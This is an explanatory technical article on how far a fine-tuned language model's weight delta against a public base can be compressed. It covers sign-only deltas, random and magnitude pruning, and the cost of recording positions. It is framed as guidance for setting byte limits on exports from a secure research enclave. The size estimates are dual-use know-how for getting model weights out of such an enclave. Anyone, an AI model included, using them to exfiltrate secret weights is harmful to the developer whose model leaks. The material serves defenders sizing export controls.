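# How far a fine-tuned model's weight changes can be compressed when its base model is public

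## What a weight delta is and how its size is measured

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are arranged in large tables called tensors. Most organisations start from a base model that another developer has trained, often one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purpose. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that fine-tuned models made up more than 99% of all language models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, in early 2025.

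Suppose a company fine-tunes a public base model and keeps the result secret, but wants outside researchers to study it. It gives them access to a secure enclave, a closed computing environment where they can work with the weights but not copy them. They may take small files out. The whole model fills many gigabytes, but the researchers can download the base at home, so only the difference between the two models is secret. To keep the model in the enclave, a limit on exports must be based on the number of bytes needed to store that difference.

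### The delta, and why it is smaller than the model

The weight delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry:

Δ = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for each weight matrix, as does nearly everyone else who compresses fine-tunes. Adding the delta to the base gives the fine-tuned model, so adding an approximate delta gives an approximation of that model.

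Subtraction alone saves no space, since the delta has as many entries as the model, but those entries are generally smaller. In the fine-tunes that Wang and colleagues examined, the standard deviation was between 0.015 and 0.05 for the base weights and between 0 and 0.02 for the changes. For three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, the changes formed narrow bell curves around zero. Weights almost never changed sign, and most of the differences were in the last few binary digits.

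Entropy is the average number of bits an entry needs at a fixed precision. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) applies the formula for the entropy of a bell curve to the layers of a delta. In this formula, entropy equals the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant, so if the changes have one sixteenth the standard deviation of the weights, each entry needs roughly log₂ 16 = 4 fewer bits.

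Four bits out of sixteen is a modest gain. The larger one comes from tolerance for error. Coarse rounding of a whole model damages everything the model learned in its original training. Coarse rounding of the delta damages only what fine-tuning added, because the base weights underneath stay at full precision. In the extreme case someone replaces every entry of the delta with zero, and what remains is still a working model, namely the base. (This will cause trouble when it comes to measuring success.)

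### What has to be true of the base

The person who rebuilds the model needs the exact base. Wang and colleagues subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from models of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which have almost the same architecture but were originally trained separately. The differences were much more widely spread than differences from a model's true base, and lacked their regular shape. Even two successive releases of one family, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, differed on average in about 4 bits per weight. Keeping the base secret gives a company little protection against anyone who can read the fine-tuned weights, because the same team's software finds a missing base by comparing the model with a handful of candidates and picking the closest.

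The tensors must also match in shape. Fine-tuning often adds new tokens to the vocabulary, the list of word pieces that a model reads and writes. This enlarges the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per token, so the table can't be subtracted entry by entry and has to go into the file whole. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) had to deal with both conditions when compressing a small fine-tune of GPT-2. It fixed the exact revision of both models, left out the resized embedding table and a dozen buffers stored in mismatched formats, and compressed the remaining 147 tensors. The omitted table holds nearly a third of GPT-2's parameters.

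In larger models, the embedding table and output layer hold a smaller share of the parameters but still add substantially to the file size. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) stored one bit per changed weight for a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B. One bit for each of the model's eight billion parameters would take about 1 GB, but their file took 2.97 GB. They do not explain the gap, but it is almost certainly because the embedding table and output layer were kept at 16 bits. These hold 1.05 billion parameters, which take 2.10 GB at 16 bits, and the other 6.98 billion take 0.87 GB at one bit, for a total of about 2.97 GB. Here the two tables had the same shapes as in the base model, so they could have been compressed too.

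### Kinds of fine-tuning

The word fine-tuning covers several procedures, and they leave different deltas behind.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe RL as now a standard stage for large models. They study RL in which an automatic checker scores the answers, for instance by checking a final answer or running tests on a program. Continued pretraining trains the model on more raw text in the same way as its original training. The text usually comes from one field or language, and there can be a great deal of it.

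All of these can change every weight. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) is small from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the base weights and trained only a pair of thin matrices for each large one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) has the formula in its usual form:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is the frozen base matrix, B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension, and α is a number that scales the change. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, but storing B and A is enough. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, to 17.5 million, which take up 35 MB at 16 bits each.

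How far a delta compresses matters mainly because full fine-tuning is still common, even though companies could use adapters instead. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the 2,307 models with usable documentation on a public leaderboard reported using LoRA alone.

### Storage formats, and exact against approximate copies

Most large models use BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and seven for the binary digits. Wang and colleagues call it the standard for large checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding, so a weight of 0.03 has to move by roughly 0.00012 before its BF16 value changes. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add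 up, but if the fine-tuned model is saved in BF16, many entries in its delta can be exactly zero.

Lossless compression restores every weight exactly, while lossy compression restores an approximation. *ZipNN* (2024) describes a lossless method that needs no base and shrinks BF16 models by 33%, to a little under 11 bits per weight. A model can be compressed further when a close reference is available. Srinivasan Ashok got successive checkpoints from late in the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, down to about 5.2 bits per weight. His GPT-2 fine-tune, stored at 32 bits per weight, still needed 21. He can't go lower because the last few digits of each change look random, and a lossless method has to record them exactly.

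An archive may have to keep every digit, and Hugging Face told Wang and colleagues that it would not accept lossy compression for model storage. Someone who wants a working copy of a secret model doesn't need an exact one. Dropping the last digits may do no harm if they are noise, so the smallest sizes for ordinary fine-tunes come from lossy methods.

### The size rule

The most convenient measure of a compressed delta is bits per parameter: its whole size in bits, divided by the number of parameters in the model. The size of the file follows at once, with eight bits to the byte:

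parameters × bits per parameter / 8 = bytes

| Model size | 16 bits (uncompressed BF16) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1.75 GB | 875 MB | 87.5 MB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 17.5 GB | 8.75 GB | 875 MB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 250 GB | 125 GB | 12.5 GB |

Bits per parameter is an average, so it can be as low as a tenth of a bit. A file reaches that size by leaving out most entries or by encoding many of them together, as an adapter's thin matrices do. The rank-16 adapter above uses 0.125 bits per parameter of the matrix it modifies.

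Most papers on the subject report a compression ratio instead, but they define it differently. In *Breaking the Compression Ceiling*, a ratio of 80× is the original size divided by the compressed size. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *Delta-CoMe* (2024) divide the compressed size by the original size, so for a 16-bit model, the 1/8 in *D-QRELO* means two bits per parameter and the 1/16 in *Delta-CoMe* means one. Srinivasan Ashok also divides this way, but his 0.66 for GPT-2 is relative to 32-bit weights.

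A compression ratio can leave out the parts of a model that a method doesn't compress. A one-bit delta of a 16-bit model should be 16 times smaller than the model, and *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* lists the method of Liu and colleagues at 16×. That figure counts only the matrices the method compresses. The file sizes Liu and colleagues report for Llama 2-7B, 13.48 GB before compression and 1.24 GB after, give a ratio of 10.87×, or 1.47 bits per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter version, where the embedding table is a smaller share of the total, the ratio was 15.41×, or 1.04 bits per parameter.

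Pruned deltas, in which most entries are zero, can also need extra space to record which entries are nonzero. The 80× figure leaves this out, counting only the 5% of entries that are kept, at 4 bits each, or 0.2 bits per parameter. If the positions follow no rule, recording them takes at least another 0.29 bits per parameter, which lowers the ratio to about 33×. If the entries were chosen at random, the file can omit their positions, because the receiver can regenerate them by running the same random-number generator from the same starting value. However, the file has to be built that way, and the ratio alone doesn't show whether it was.

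*DeltaDQ* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the surviving entries of a pruned delta by value into groups and stores each group as a separate sparse matrix. With more groups, each entry needs fewer bits inside its group, and the paper's formula for the compression ratio counts only those bits. The formula gives 128× for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 16 groups for 4-bit values, every entry in a group is identical, so the formula divides by zero, yet accuracy on the paper's test stays at 52.69%. The information that distinguishes the values is now in the record of which entry belongs to which group, and a real file has to include that record.

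### How much of the fine-tune survives

A compressed delta is measured by its file size and by how well the model rebuilt from it performs. The performance score can be misleading because the base model can already do a lot without the delta. For example, if the base scores 60 on a test and the fine-tuned model scores 61, a rebuilt model that scores 60 has kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's score. Yet the compressed delta may have preserved none of the fine-tuning, since the base scores 60 without any delta.

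Performance retention corrects for this by counting only the gain over the base. Li and colleagues define it as:

retention = (compressed − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

In the example it is zero. A retention of 100% means the whole gain survived, and a negative retention means the compressed delta left the model worse than the base.

The most important tests for later comparisons are in mathematics. GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains competition problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder contest whose answers are whole numbers. Its two papers each year have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Base models often do badly on these tests and fine-tunes do well, so the score difference used to calculate retention is large. In *Delta-CoMe*, a base model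 scored 11.0 on GSM8K and its fine-tune scored 55.2. The compressed version scored 53.6, so its retention is 42.6 / 44.2, or 96%.

Narrow gaps between the base's and the fine-tune's scores are also common, and they make a delta's share of the fine-tune's score misleading. Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The base scored 72.6, the fine-tune 77.4, and a one-bit delta 73.8, which is 95% of the fine-tune's score but a retention of only 25%. A low-rank delta of the same model scored 69.5, which is 90% of the fine-tune's score but a retention of −65%. The retention figures also deserve some caution, since the gap between base and fine-tune is only eight tasks.

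Fine-tuning sometimes lowers a model's score. Mistral-7B scored 37.76 on GSM8K before its developer fine-tuned it into a chat model and 32.75 afterwards. When Liu and colleagues compressed that chat model with a rough first version of their method, it scored 38.82. They attribute the higher score to the strength of the base model. The compression had apparently undone some of the effects of fine-tuning, including the damage. Retention has no sensible meaning in such a case, and when a compressed model beats its original, the base's score is worth checking. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov report compressed models that slightly outscore the originals on average, but they give no base scores, so their results don't show how much of the fine-tuning survived.

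Retention is also specific to the test used to measure it. If a company fine-tuned its model for something that no public test covers, high retention on GSM8K is only indirect evidence that compression preserved the secret part.

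## Keeping only the sign of each weight change

BitDelta, the method of Liu and colleagues, stores one bit for most weights, which records whether fine-tuning moved the weight up or down. It replaces the distance each weight moved with one average distance per matrix.

### Signs and one scale per matrix

For each weight matrix, the software subtracts the base matrix from the fine-tuned one to get Δ. It replaces every positive entry of Δ with +1 and every other entry, including any zeros, with −1. Then it multiplies the whole matrix of signs by a single positive number α, the scale:

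Δ̂ = α · Sign(Δ)

The file contains only the signs and α.

The best value of α was known long before anyone applied it to deltas. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived it for image-recognition networks whose weights they reduced to one bit each. They measure the error as the sum of squared differences. For n entries Δᵢ with stored signs Bᵢ, that is

E = Σ(Δᵢ − αBᵢ)² = ΣΔᵢ² − 2αΣΔᵢBᵢ + nα²

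The last term contains no signs because Bᵢ² is always 1. The signs matter only in the middle term, and E is smallest when every product ΔᵢBᵢ is positive, so each Bᵢ should simply be the sign of its Δᵢ. The middle sum then becomes Σ|Δᵢ|, and what remains is a parabola in α. Its slope, 2nα − 2Σ|Δᵢ|, is zero at

α = Σ|Δᵢ| / n

This is the mean absolute change. Putting it back into the formula gives the smallest possible error, E = ΣΔᵢ² − nα².

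Here is the calculation for a matrix with two rows and three columns, in thousandths:

| Entry | Base | Fine-tuned | Change | Stored change | Rebuilt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 31 | 33 | +2 | +3 | 34 |
| Row 1, column 2 | −12 | −13 | −1 | −3 | −15 |
| Row 1, column 3 | 20 | 26 | +6 | +3 | 23 |
| Row 2, column 1 | −45 | −48 | −3 | −3 | −48 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 8 | 9 | +1 | +3 | 11 |
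| Row 2, column 3 | 17 | 12 | −5 | −3 | 14 |

The absolute values of the six changes add up to 18, so the scale is 18/6 = 3. The squared errors add up to 22 and the squared changes to 76, so the approximation loses 29% of the delta's squared size. A scale of 2 or 4 would raise the total squared error to 28. The six changes take 96 bits at 16 bits each, while the compressed version takes six bits for the signs and 16 for the scale. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the 16 bits for the scale are negligible next to the 16.8 million bits for the signs.

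### The size of the error

Dividing the smallest error by the delta's squared size gives the share that any matrix loses:

share lost = 1 − (mean of |Δ|)² / (mean of Δ²)

If the changes are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the mean of Δ² is σ² and the mean of |Δ| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The share of the delta's squared length that is lost is then 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, so the error is about 60% as long as the delta.

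The loss depends on how the sizes of the changes are distributed. It is zero if all changes have the same size, and it grows when a few are much larger than the rest. Weights that fine-tuning left unchanged also add to the loss, because one bit cannot record "unchanged" and the method moves those weights down by α. If half the changes are zero and the other half follow a normal distribution, the share lost rises to 68%.

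### Why the model can still behave like the fine-tune

An error of 60% in the weight changes is a much smaller error in the weights themselves. If the changes have one sixteenth the standard deviation of the weights, the rebuilt weights are off by only about 4%. That explains why the model still works, but not why it keeps what fine-tuning taught it, since dropping the changes altogether loses everything from fine-tuning yet puts the weights off by only about 6%.

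A better explanation looks at the direction of the errors. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, start from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Their analysis adds up gradients along the path from the fine-tuned weights to the edited ones. For a small edit this comes to

change in loss ≈ Σ eᵢgᵢ

where eᵢ is the error in one weight and gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. With billions of weights, errors that have nothing to do with the gradients mostly cancel out. Dropping the delta is a different kind of error, since it undoes every step that training took to lower the loss, and those errors add up.

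BitDelta makes small weight changes too large and large ones too small, and the two kinds of error balance exactly within each matrix. The sum in the formula can still be nonzero, because each error is multiplied by its own gradient. Tang and colleagues estimated the sum on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and found that it was above zero, which is consistent with the compressed model's somewhat lower accuracy.

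In their experiments on the same model, keeping the signs but drawing the size of each change at random, with the true average as the mean, worked about as well as using BitDelta's uniform size. Changing the average quickly lowered the scores. This makes sense, because a wrong average stretches or shrinks the entire delta, and that error can't cancel out.

Not all of the signs have to be kept. Tang and colleagues reversed some of the changes at random and enlarged the others to compensate. For example, if they reversed a tenth of the changes at full size, they would multiply the rest by about 1.22. The model stayed close to the original as long as the reversed part was small.

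Errors that align with the gradients, however, do much more damage. In another test, Tang and colleagues multiplied some changes by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and adjusted the rest to compensate. When they picked the changes at random, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. When they picked them by whether the change and its gradient had the same sign, accuracy fell to 27% in the mildest case and to almost zero in the others. The 36% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a compressed model will perform. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov make the same point about compression in general, citing several earlier methods that did better by matching a layer's outputs than by matching its weights.

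### Adjusting the scales

Because the scale matters so much, Liu and colleagues use the mean absolute change only as its starting value. In a second stage, which they call scale distillation, they freeze the base weights and the signs and train only the scales. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 224 scales, one for each of the seven matrices in each of its 32 layers.

The compressed model and the original fine-tune process the same text, and at every position each produces logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Training adjusts the scales to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of logits. The text is 800 samples of 128 tokens each from C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. At four samples per step, training takes 200 steps and covers about 100,000 tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes roughly ten minutes on six data-centre GPUs. The choice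 of text reportedly makes little difference, so someone with access to the fine-tuned model can train the scales without its training data.

In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that distillation reduced the mismatch in outputs for Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, from 0.41 to 0.052. Distillation also raised test scores substantially. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions, Meta's own Llama 2-7B Chat kept only 34% of its gain over the base model with the plain averages and 94% after distillation. On GSM8K, retention rose from 51% to 73%. The 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 41.63 on TruthfulQA with the plain averages, below the base model's 44.82. Distillation raised its score to 51.37, compared with 52.77 for the original chat model.

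In one of the paper's examples, Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, another chat model, for a casual advertising slogan of fewer than ten words. The model wrote a stiff 17-word sentence with the plain averages, and a livelier ten-word one, still one word too long, after distillation.

Distillation makes the compressed copy match the original more closely, which can lower its score on a benchmark. The compressed copy of Mistral-7B's chat version beat the original on GSM8K after the first stage, but fell to 31.54 after distillation, slightly below the original.

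### What stays uncompressed

BitDelta applies only to the large matrices inside the model's layers. The embedding table and the output layer stay at 16 bits. Liu and colleagues write that these could be compressed too, but they left this for later because fine-tunes differ in their vocabularies. If a share f of the parameters stays at 16 bits and the rest takes one bit, the average is

bits per parameter = 1 + 15f

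In Llama 2-7B, f is 3.9%, which gives 1.58 bits per parameter and a file about 10 times smaller than the model. In Llama 2-70B, f is under 0.8%, which gives 1.11 bits per parameter and a file about 14 times smaller. This is why the paper says "more than 10×" rather than 16×.

The paper's compression factors, 10.87 and 15.41, are slightly too high. The delta sizes are consistent with the method only if they are in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes used for the full models. In decimal units, the delta for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.33 GB rather than 1.24, and the delta for the 70-billion-parameter model takes 9.6 GB rather than 8.95.

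Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies, so f has grown. When Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov applied BitDelta to three models with 8 to 15 billion parameters from 2024 and 2025, the files were only 5 to 8 times smaller than the models. A limit on exports shouldn't rely on this overhead, because it can be avoided.

### More bits or more scales

The method can be repeated on the error it leaves. After the first pass, the software treats the rebuilt model as a new base, subtracts it from the fine-tune, and stores the signs and scale of what remains. Each pass adds one bit per compressed weight. In the worked example, the second scale is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the squared error falls from 22 to 5.3. For normally distributed changes, a second pass cuts the share lost from 36% to about 13%.

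Liu and colleagues repeated this up to eight times on Vicuna-7B, but the first bit had already captured nearly everything that TruthfulQA and GSM8K can detect. On TruthfulQA, the base scored 38.96 and the fine-tune 50.36. One bit gave 49.97 and eight bits gave 50.15, so the share of the fine-tune's gain that was kept rose from 97% to 98%. On GSM8K, the score fell from 20.17 with one bit to 18.80 with eight, because the fine-tune itself scored only 19.03.

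Tang and colleagues found larger gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct when they sorted the changes into groups by size and gave each group its own average. Scores rose markedly with the number of groups, and with 16 groups the compressed models scored higher than the originals.

Using more scales is a refinement that takes fewer resources. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov store one for each row or each column of a matrix, whichever reproduces the layer's outputs better. In the worked example, a scale per column would cut the squared error from 22 to 1, because the two changes in each column are almost the same size. Real columns have thousands of entries, and their changes vary far more in size. The extra scales added only 6 MB to the file for their 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with one scale per matrix, average accuracy rose by 0.28 points for that model and 0.66 for a second,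 and fell by 0.06 for a third. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that the extra scales improve accuracy.

### Results on the chat models of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested BitDelta on 17 fine-tunes from the Llama 2, Mistral and MPT families. The table lists scores for some of them, giving the base, the fine-tune and the compressed version in that order. The retention figures are calculated from these scores.

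| Fine-tune | TruthfulQA scores | Retention | GSM8K scores | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | 38.96 / 45.32 / 44.95 | 94% | 13.57 / 22.74 / 20.24 | 73% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | 36.90 / 43.95 / 43.47 | 93% | 22.74 / 33.13 / 31.92 | 88% |
| WizardLM-13B | 36.90 / 47.17 / 46.67 | 95% | 22.74 / 42.38 / 41.62 | 96% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (7B) | 42.60 / 47.34 / 46.24 | 77% | 37.76 / 68.84 / 57.70 | 64% |
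| Llama 2-70B Chat | 44.82 / 52.77 / 51.37 | 82% | 52.69 / 47.61 / 48.82 | no gain to keep |
| Solar-0-70B | 44.82 / 62.03 / 62.03 | 100% | 52.69 / 56.18 / 56.63 | 113% |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 44.82 / 60.06 / 58.57 | 90% | 52.69 / 40.33 / 40.18 | no gain to keep |

Most of the gain on TruthfulQA survives compression. The GSM8K results are more mixed, and some of the percentages are based on small differences between the base and fine-tuned scores. The 113% for Solar, a 70-billion-parameter fine-tune by the company Upstage, is based on a gain of only 3.5 points. The other two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes scored lower on GSM8K than their base model, so they had no gain to preserve, but their compressed versions scored close to the uncompressed fine-tunes.

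The most worrying result is for OpenChat 3.5, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning raised its GSM8K score by 31 points, the largest gain in the paper, and the compressed version lost 11 of them. Distillation did not help, since the compressed model had scored 57.77 before it. This result appears only in the appendix, while the main text describes distilled models as within one or two points of the originals on both tests. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that models that gain more from fine-tuning lose more when compressed.

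Liu and colleagues also report an "adjusted average" of the remaining tests, which cover common sense, general reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. Llama 2-7B Chat scored 59.81 before compression and 59.88 after, but its base model scored 60.53, so discarding the weight changes entirely would have given a higher score than keeping them. The same is true of the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which scored 68.82 before compression and 69.14 after, compared with 71.81 for its base. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and highlight TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MT-Bench instead. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies in conversation out of ten. After compression, Llama 2-7B Chat's score fell from 6.56 to 6.47 and OpenChat's from 7.74 to 7.38, but the paper gives no scores for the base models, so it is unknown how much of the improvement from fine-tuning was kept.

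The appendix also has copying errors. In the row for one 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, six scores match those of the 7-billion version to the second decimal, so that row is best ignored. The authors also warn that compression may remove some of a model's alignment training, which is meant to keep it from doing harm, but they did not measure this.

These results are from 2024 and cover lightly trained chat models. Tests on heavily trained models in 2026 gave worse results. Li and colleagues found that a one-bit delta of a mathematics fine-tune kept only 40% of an 83-point gain on GSM8K.

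## Discarding most of the weight changes

A one-bit delta can't get much smaller than one bit per parameter, because it stores the sign of every weight's change. A smaller file has to leave entries out. Pruning sets most of the changes to zero, returning those weights to their base values, and stores only the rest.

### Dropping changes at random

DARE ("drop and rescale"), the best-known method for pruning weight changes, chooses at random which ones to keep (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*). It sets each change to zero with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p. At a drop rate of 90%, a change of +2 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming +20.

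The division keeps the expected change the same:

expected value = p · 0 + (1 − p) · Δ/(1 − p) = Δ

The variance, which is the expected squared error of an entry, is

variance = (1 − p) · Δ²/(1 − p)² − Δ² = Δ² · p/(1 − p)

This is 9Δ² at a drop rate of 90% and 99Δ² at 99%, so the error is about three times as long as the delta at 90% and ten times as long at 99%. The error of a one-bit delta is about 60% as long as the delta.

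A model can tolerate such errors because each output of a layer is the sum of thousands of products, one for each input. Suppose the changes contribute 4,096 products of equal size c to one output. If all have the same sign, they add up to 4,096c. Random dropping at 90% typically adds an error of 3 × √4,096 × c = 192c, less than 5% of the sum. At 99%, the error is about 16%. But if the signs are random, the products largely cancel and the sum is typically only 64c, so even at 90% the error is three times as large as the sum. Dropping therefore works best when the changes in a row shift the output in the same direction, or when the whole delta is so small that the error is negligible compared with the base model's own output.

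Yu and colleagues checked this on WizardMath-7B, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama 2. They compared the model's internal representations before and after dropping 90% of the changes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer, but fell to about 0.68 without the rescaling step. Tang and colleagues found that rescaling also gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a consistently lower loss.

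### How much can go

Yu and colleagues tested drop rates from 10% to 90%, and then 99%, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or following instructions. Most lost little at 90%. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still did well, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed. Larger models generally tolerated more dropping, but WizardLM-70B, which follows general instructions, already did much worse at 90% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests. Yu and colleagues suggest that such requests depend on more of the changes, and on how they interact. If so, results on school mathematics are weak evidence of how much can be dropped from a general assistant.

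DARE also depends on the size of the changes. It worked when most of them were within about 0.002. Yu and colleagues tested larger changes by comparing WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model, with Llama 2 instead of its true base, a version of Code Llama. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. Measured from Code Llama, the changes were usually within 0.0002, but measured from Llama 2 they often exceeded 0.01. Dropping 10% of these larger changes lowered the model's HumanEval score from 63.41 to zero. The paper concludes that DARE is not feasible after continued pretraining, when changes can reach about 0.03, which is as large as typical weights.

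In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a mathematics model trained partly on Proof-Pile-2, a large collection of mathematical text. Its average weight change was 0.017, more than 20 times that of Abel-7B, an ordinary mathematics fine-tune. Randomly dropping 10% of its weight changes lowered its GSM8K score from 64.5 to 51, and dropping 30% lowered it to zero. Li and colleagues likewise report that existing compression methods fail on models fine-tuned on large datasets.

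### Keeping the largest changes

Magnitude pruning keeps the largest changes instead of choosing which to keep at random, and its squared error is much smaller. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 10% hold 44% of the delta's squared size. Keeping only those gives a squared error of 56% of the delta's squared size, compared with 900% for dropping 90% of the changes at random.

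Yet random dropping usually works much better. The table gives GSM8K scores that Jiang and colleagues measured for two sizes of WizardMath. Their compression ratios for these two methods count only the values kept, so "128×" means that they kept one change in 128.

| Changes kept | 7B, random | 7B, largest | 70B, random | 70B, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.49 | 55.49 | 81.80 | 81.80 |
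| 1 in 2 | 53.67 | 52.00 | 80.89 | 74.29 |
| 1 in 8 | 50.11 | 32.37 | 80.28 | 30.47 |
| 1 in 16 | 48.59 | 15.84 | 81.12 | 38.43 |
| 1 in 32 | 46.09 | 2.27 | not tested | not tested |
| 1 in 64 | 29.94 | 0.30 | not tested | not tested |
| 1 in 128 | 1.81 | 0.00 | 79.07 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 256 | not tested | not tested | 71.72 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 512 | not tested | not tested | 37.45 | 0.00 |

Jiang and colleagues don't list base scores, but Liu and colleagues measured 52.69 for the base Llama 2-70B, possibly with a somewhat different test set-up. Compared with that score, the larger fine-tuned model retained roughly 91% of its gain when one in 128 weight changes was kept, and 65% when one in 256 was kept. With one in 512, it scored below the base model.

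The likely reason, which also explains why signs work so well, is that random errors mostly cancel out, while the errors from magnitude pruning add up because they all undo some of the training. Dividing the remaining changes by 1 − p doesn't help. For normally distributed changes, the largest 30% account for 58% of the total movement, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the total nearly twice as large as it should be. When Yu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, its GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37.

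When the weight changes are large, the ranking reverses and magnitude pruning beats DARE. In Deng and colleagues' tests on the model trained on Proof-Pile-2, magnitude pruning scored 61 at a drop rate of 30%, while DARE scored zero. WANDA, a related method that multiplies the size of each change by the typical size of the input it acts on, scored 62.5 at that rate and 54.5 at 50%. Both magnitude pruning and WANDA fell to about 32 at 60%, so they allow more pruning than DARE on such models, but not enough to make the files very small.

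### Repairs for high drop rates

At a drop rate of 99%, DARE multiplies each surviving change by 100. Deng and colleagues found that a smaller multiplier often works better. With a multiplier of 1/q, the expected change becomes (1 − p)Δ/q and the variance p(1 − p)Δ²/q². For BERT, a small language model, the best q on a test of sentiment in film reviews was about 0.033, a multiplier of about 30. Each change then averages 30% of its original size, but the variance falls from 99Δ² to about 9Δ². One can choose q by trying several values and comparing the model's outputs with those of the original fine-tuned model on a single batch of text, so the method needs neither labelled data nor further training.

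The repair helps a great deal but does not fully restore the original model's performance. Deng and colleagues tested four mathematics fine-tunes on GSM8K, and all four scored zero when DARE discarded 99% of their weight changes. With the best adjusted multiplier, Abel-7B scored 21.30 (58.32 before pruning), MetaMath-7B 34.87 (65.50) and WizardMath-7B 35.63 (54.90). A fine-tune of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 19.17 (42.00). At 95%, the three larger models scored between 47 and 60.

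Their second repair adds a penalty during fine-tuning for moving far from the base weights, which keeps the changes small. BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, then lost little performance even with 99.9% of the changes discarded. An outsider can't apply this to a finished model, but a developer who trains with such a penalty for other reasons may unintentionally make the delta easier to compress.

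By 2026 random dropping had become mainly a tool for merging several fine-tunes into one model. *Skill Weaving* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that sparsity alone brings limited benefit when running models on current hardware, and it compresses its deltas in other ways. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only needs a small file and can rebuild the full weights later.

### What the positions cost

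If a share s of a delta's entries survives in no particular pattern, the smallest possible record of their positions takes, in bits per parameter,

H(s) = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

For s = 1%, this gives 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.081 bits per parameter. Storing a sign for each remaining change adds 0.01, for a total of about 0.091 bits. The weight changes for a model with 7 billion parameters then take up about 80 MB.

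| Changes kept | Position bits per survivor | Positions, bits per parameter | Signs, bits per parameter | File for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.722 | 0.2 | 807 MB |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.469 | 0.1 | 498 MB |
| 5% | 5.7 | 0.286 | 0.05 | 294 MB |
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 79 MB |
| 0.1% | 11.4 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 11 MB |

When fewer weight changes are kept, recording the position of each one takes more bits. Halving the share kept adds about one bit per kept change, while the sign always takes one bit. If 1% of the changes are kept and only their signs are stored, positions take up 89% of the file. This limits how much space coarser values can save. At 1%, replacing 4-bit values with signs shrinks the file by only a quarter.

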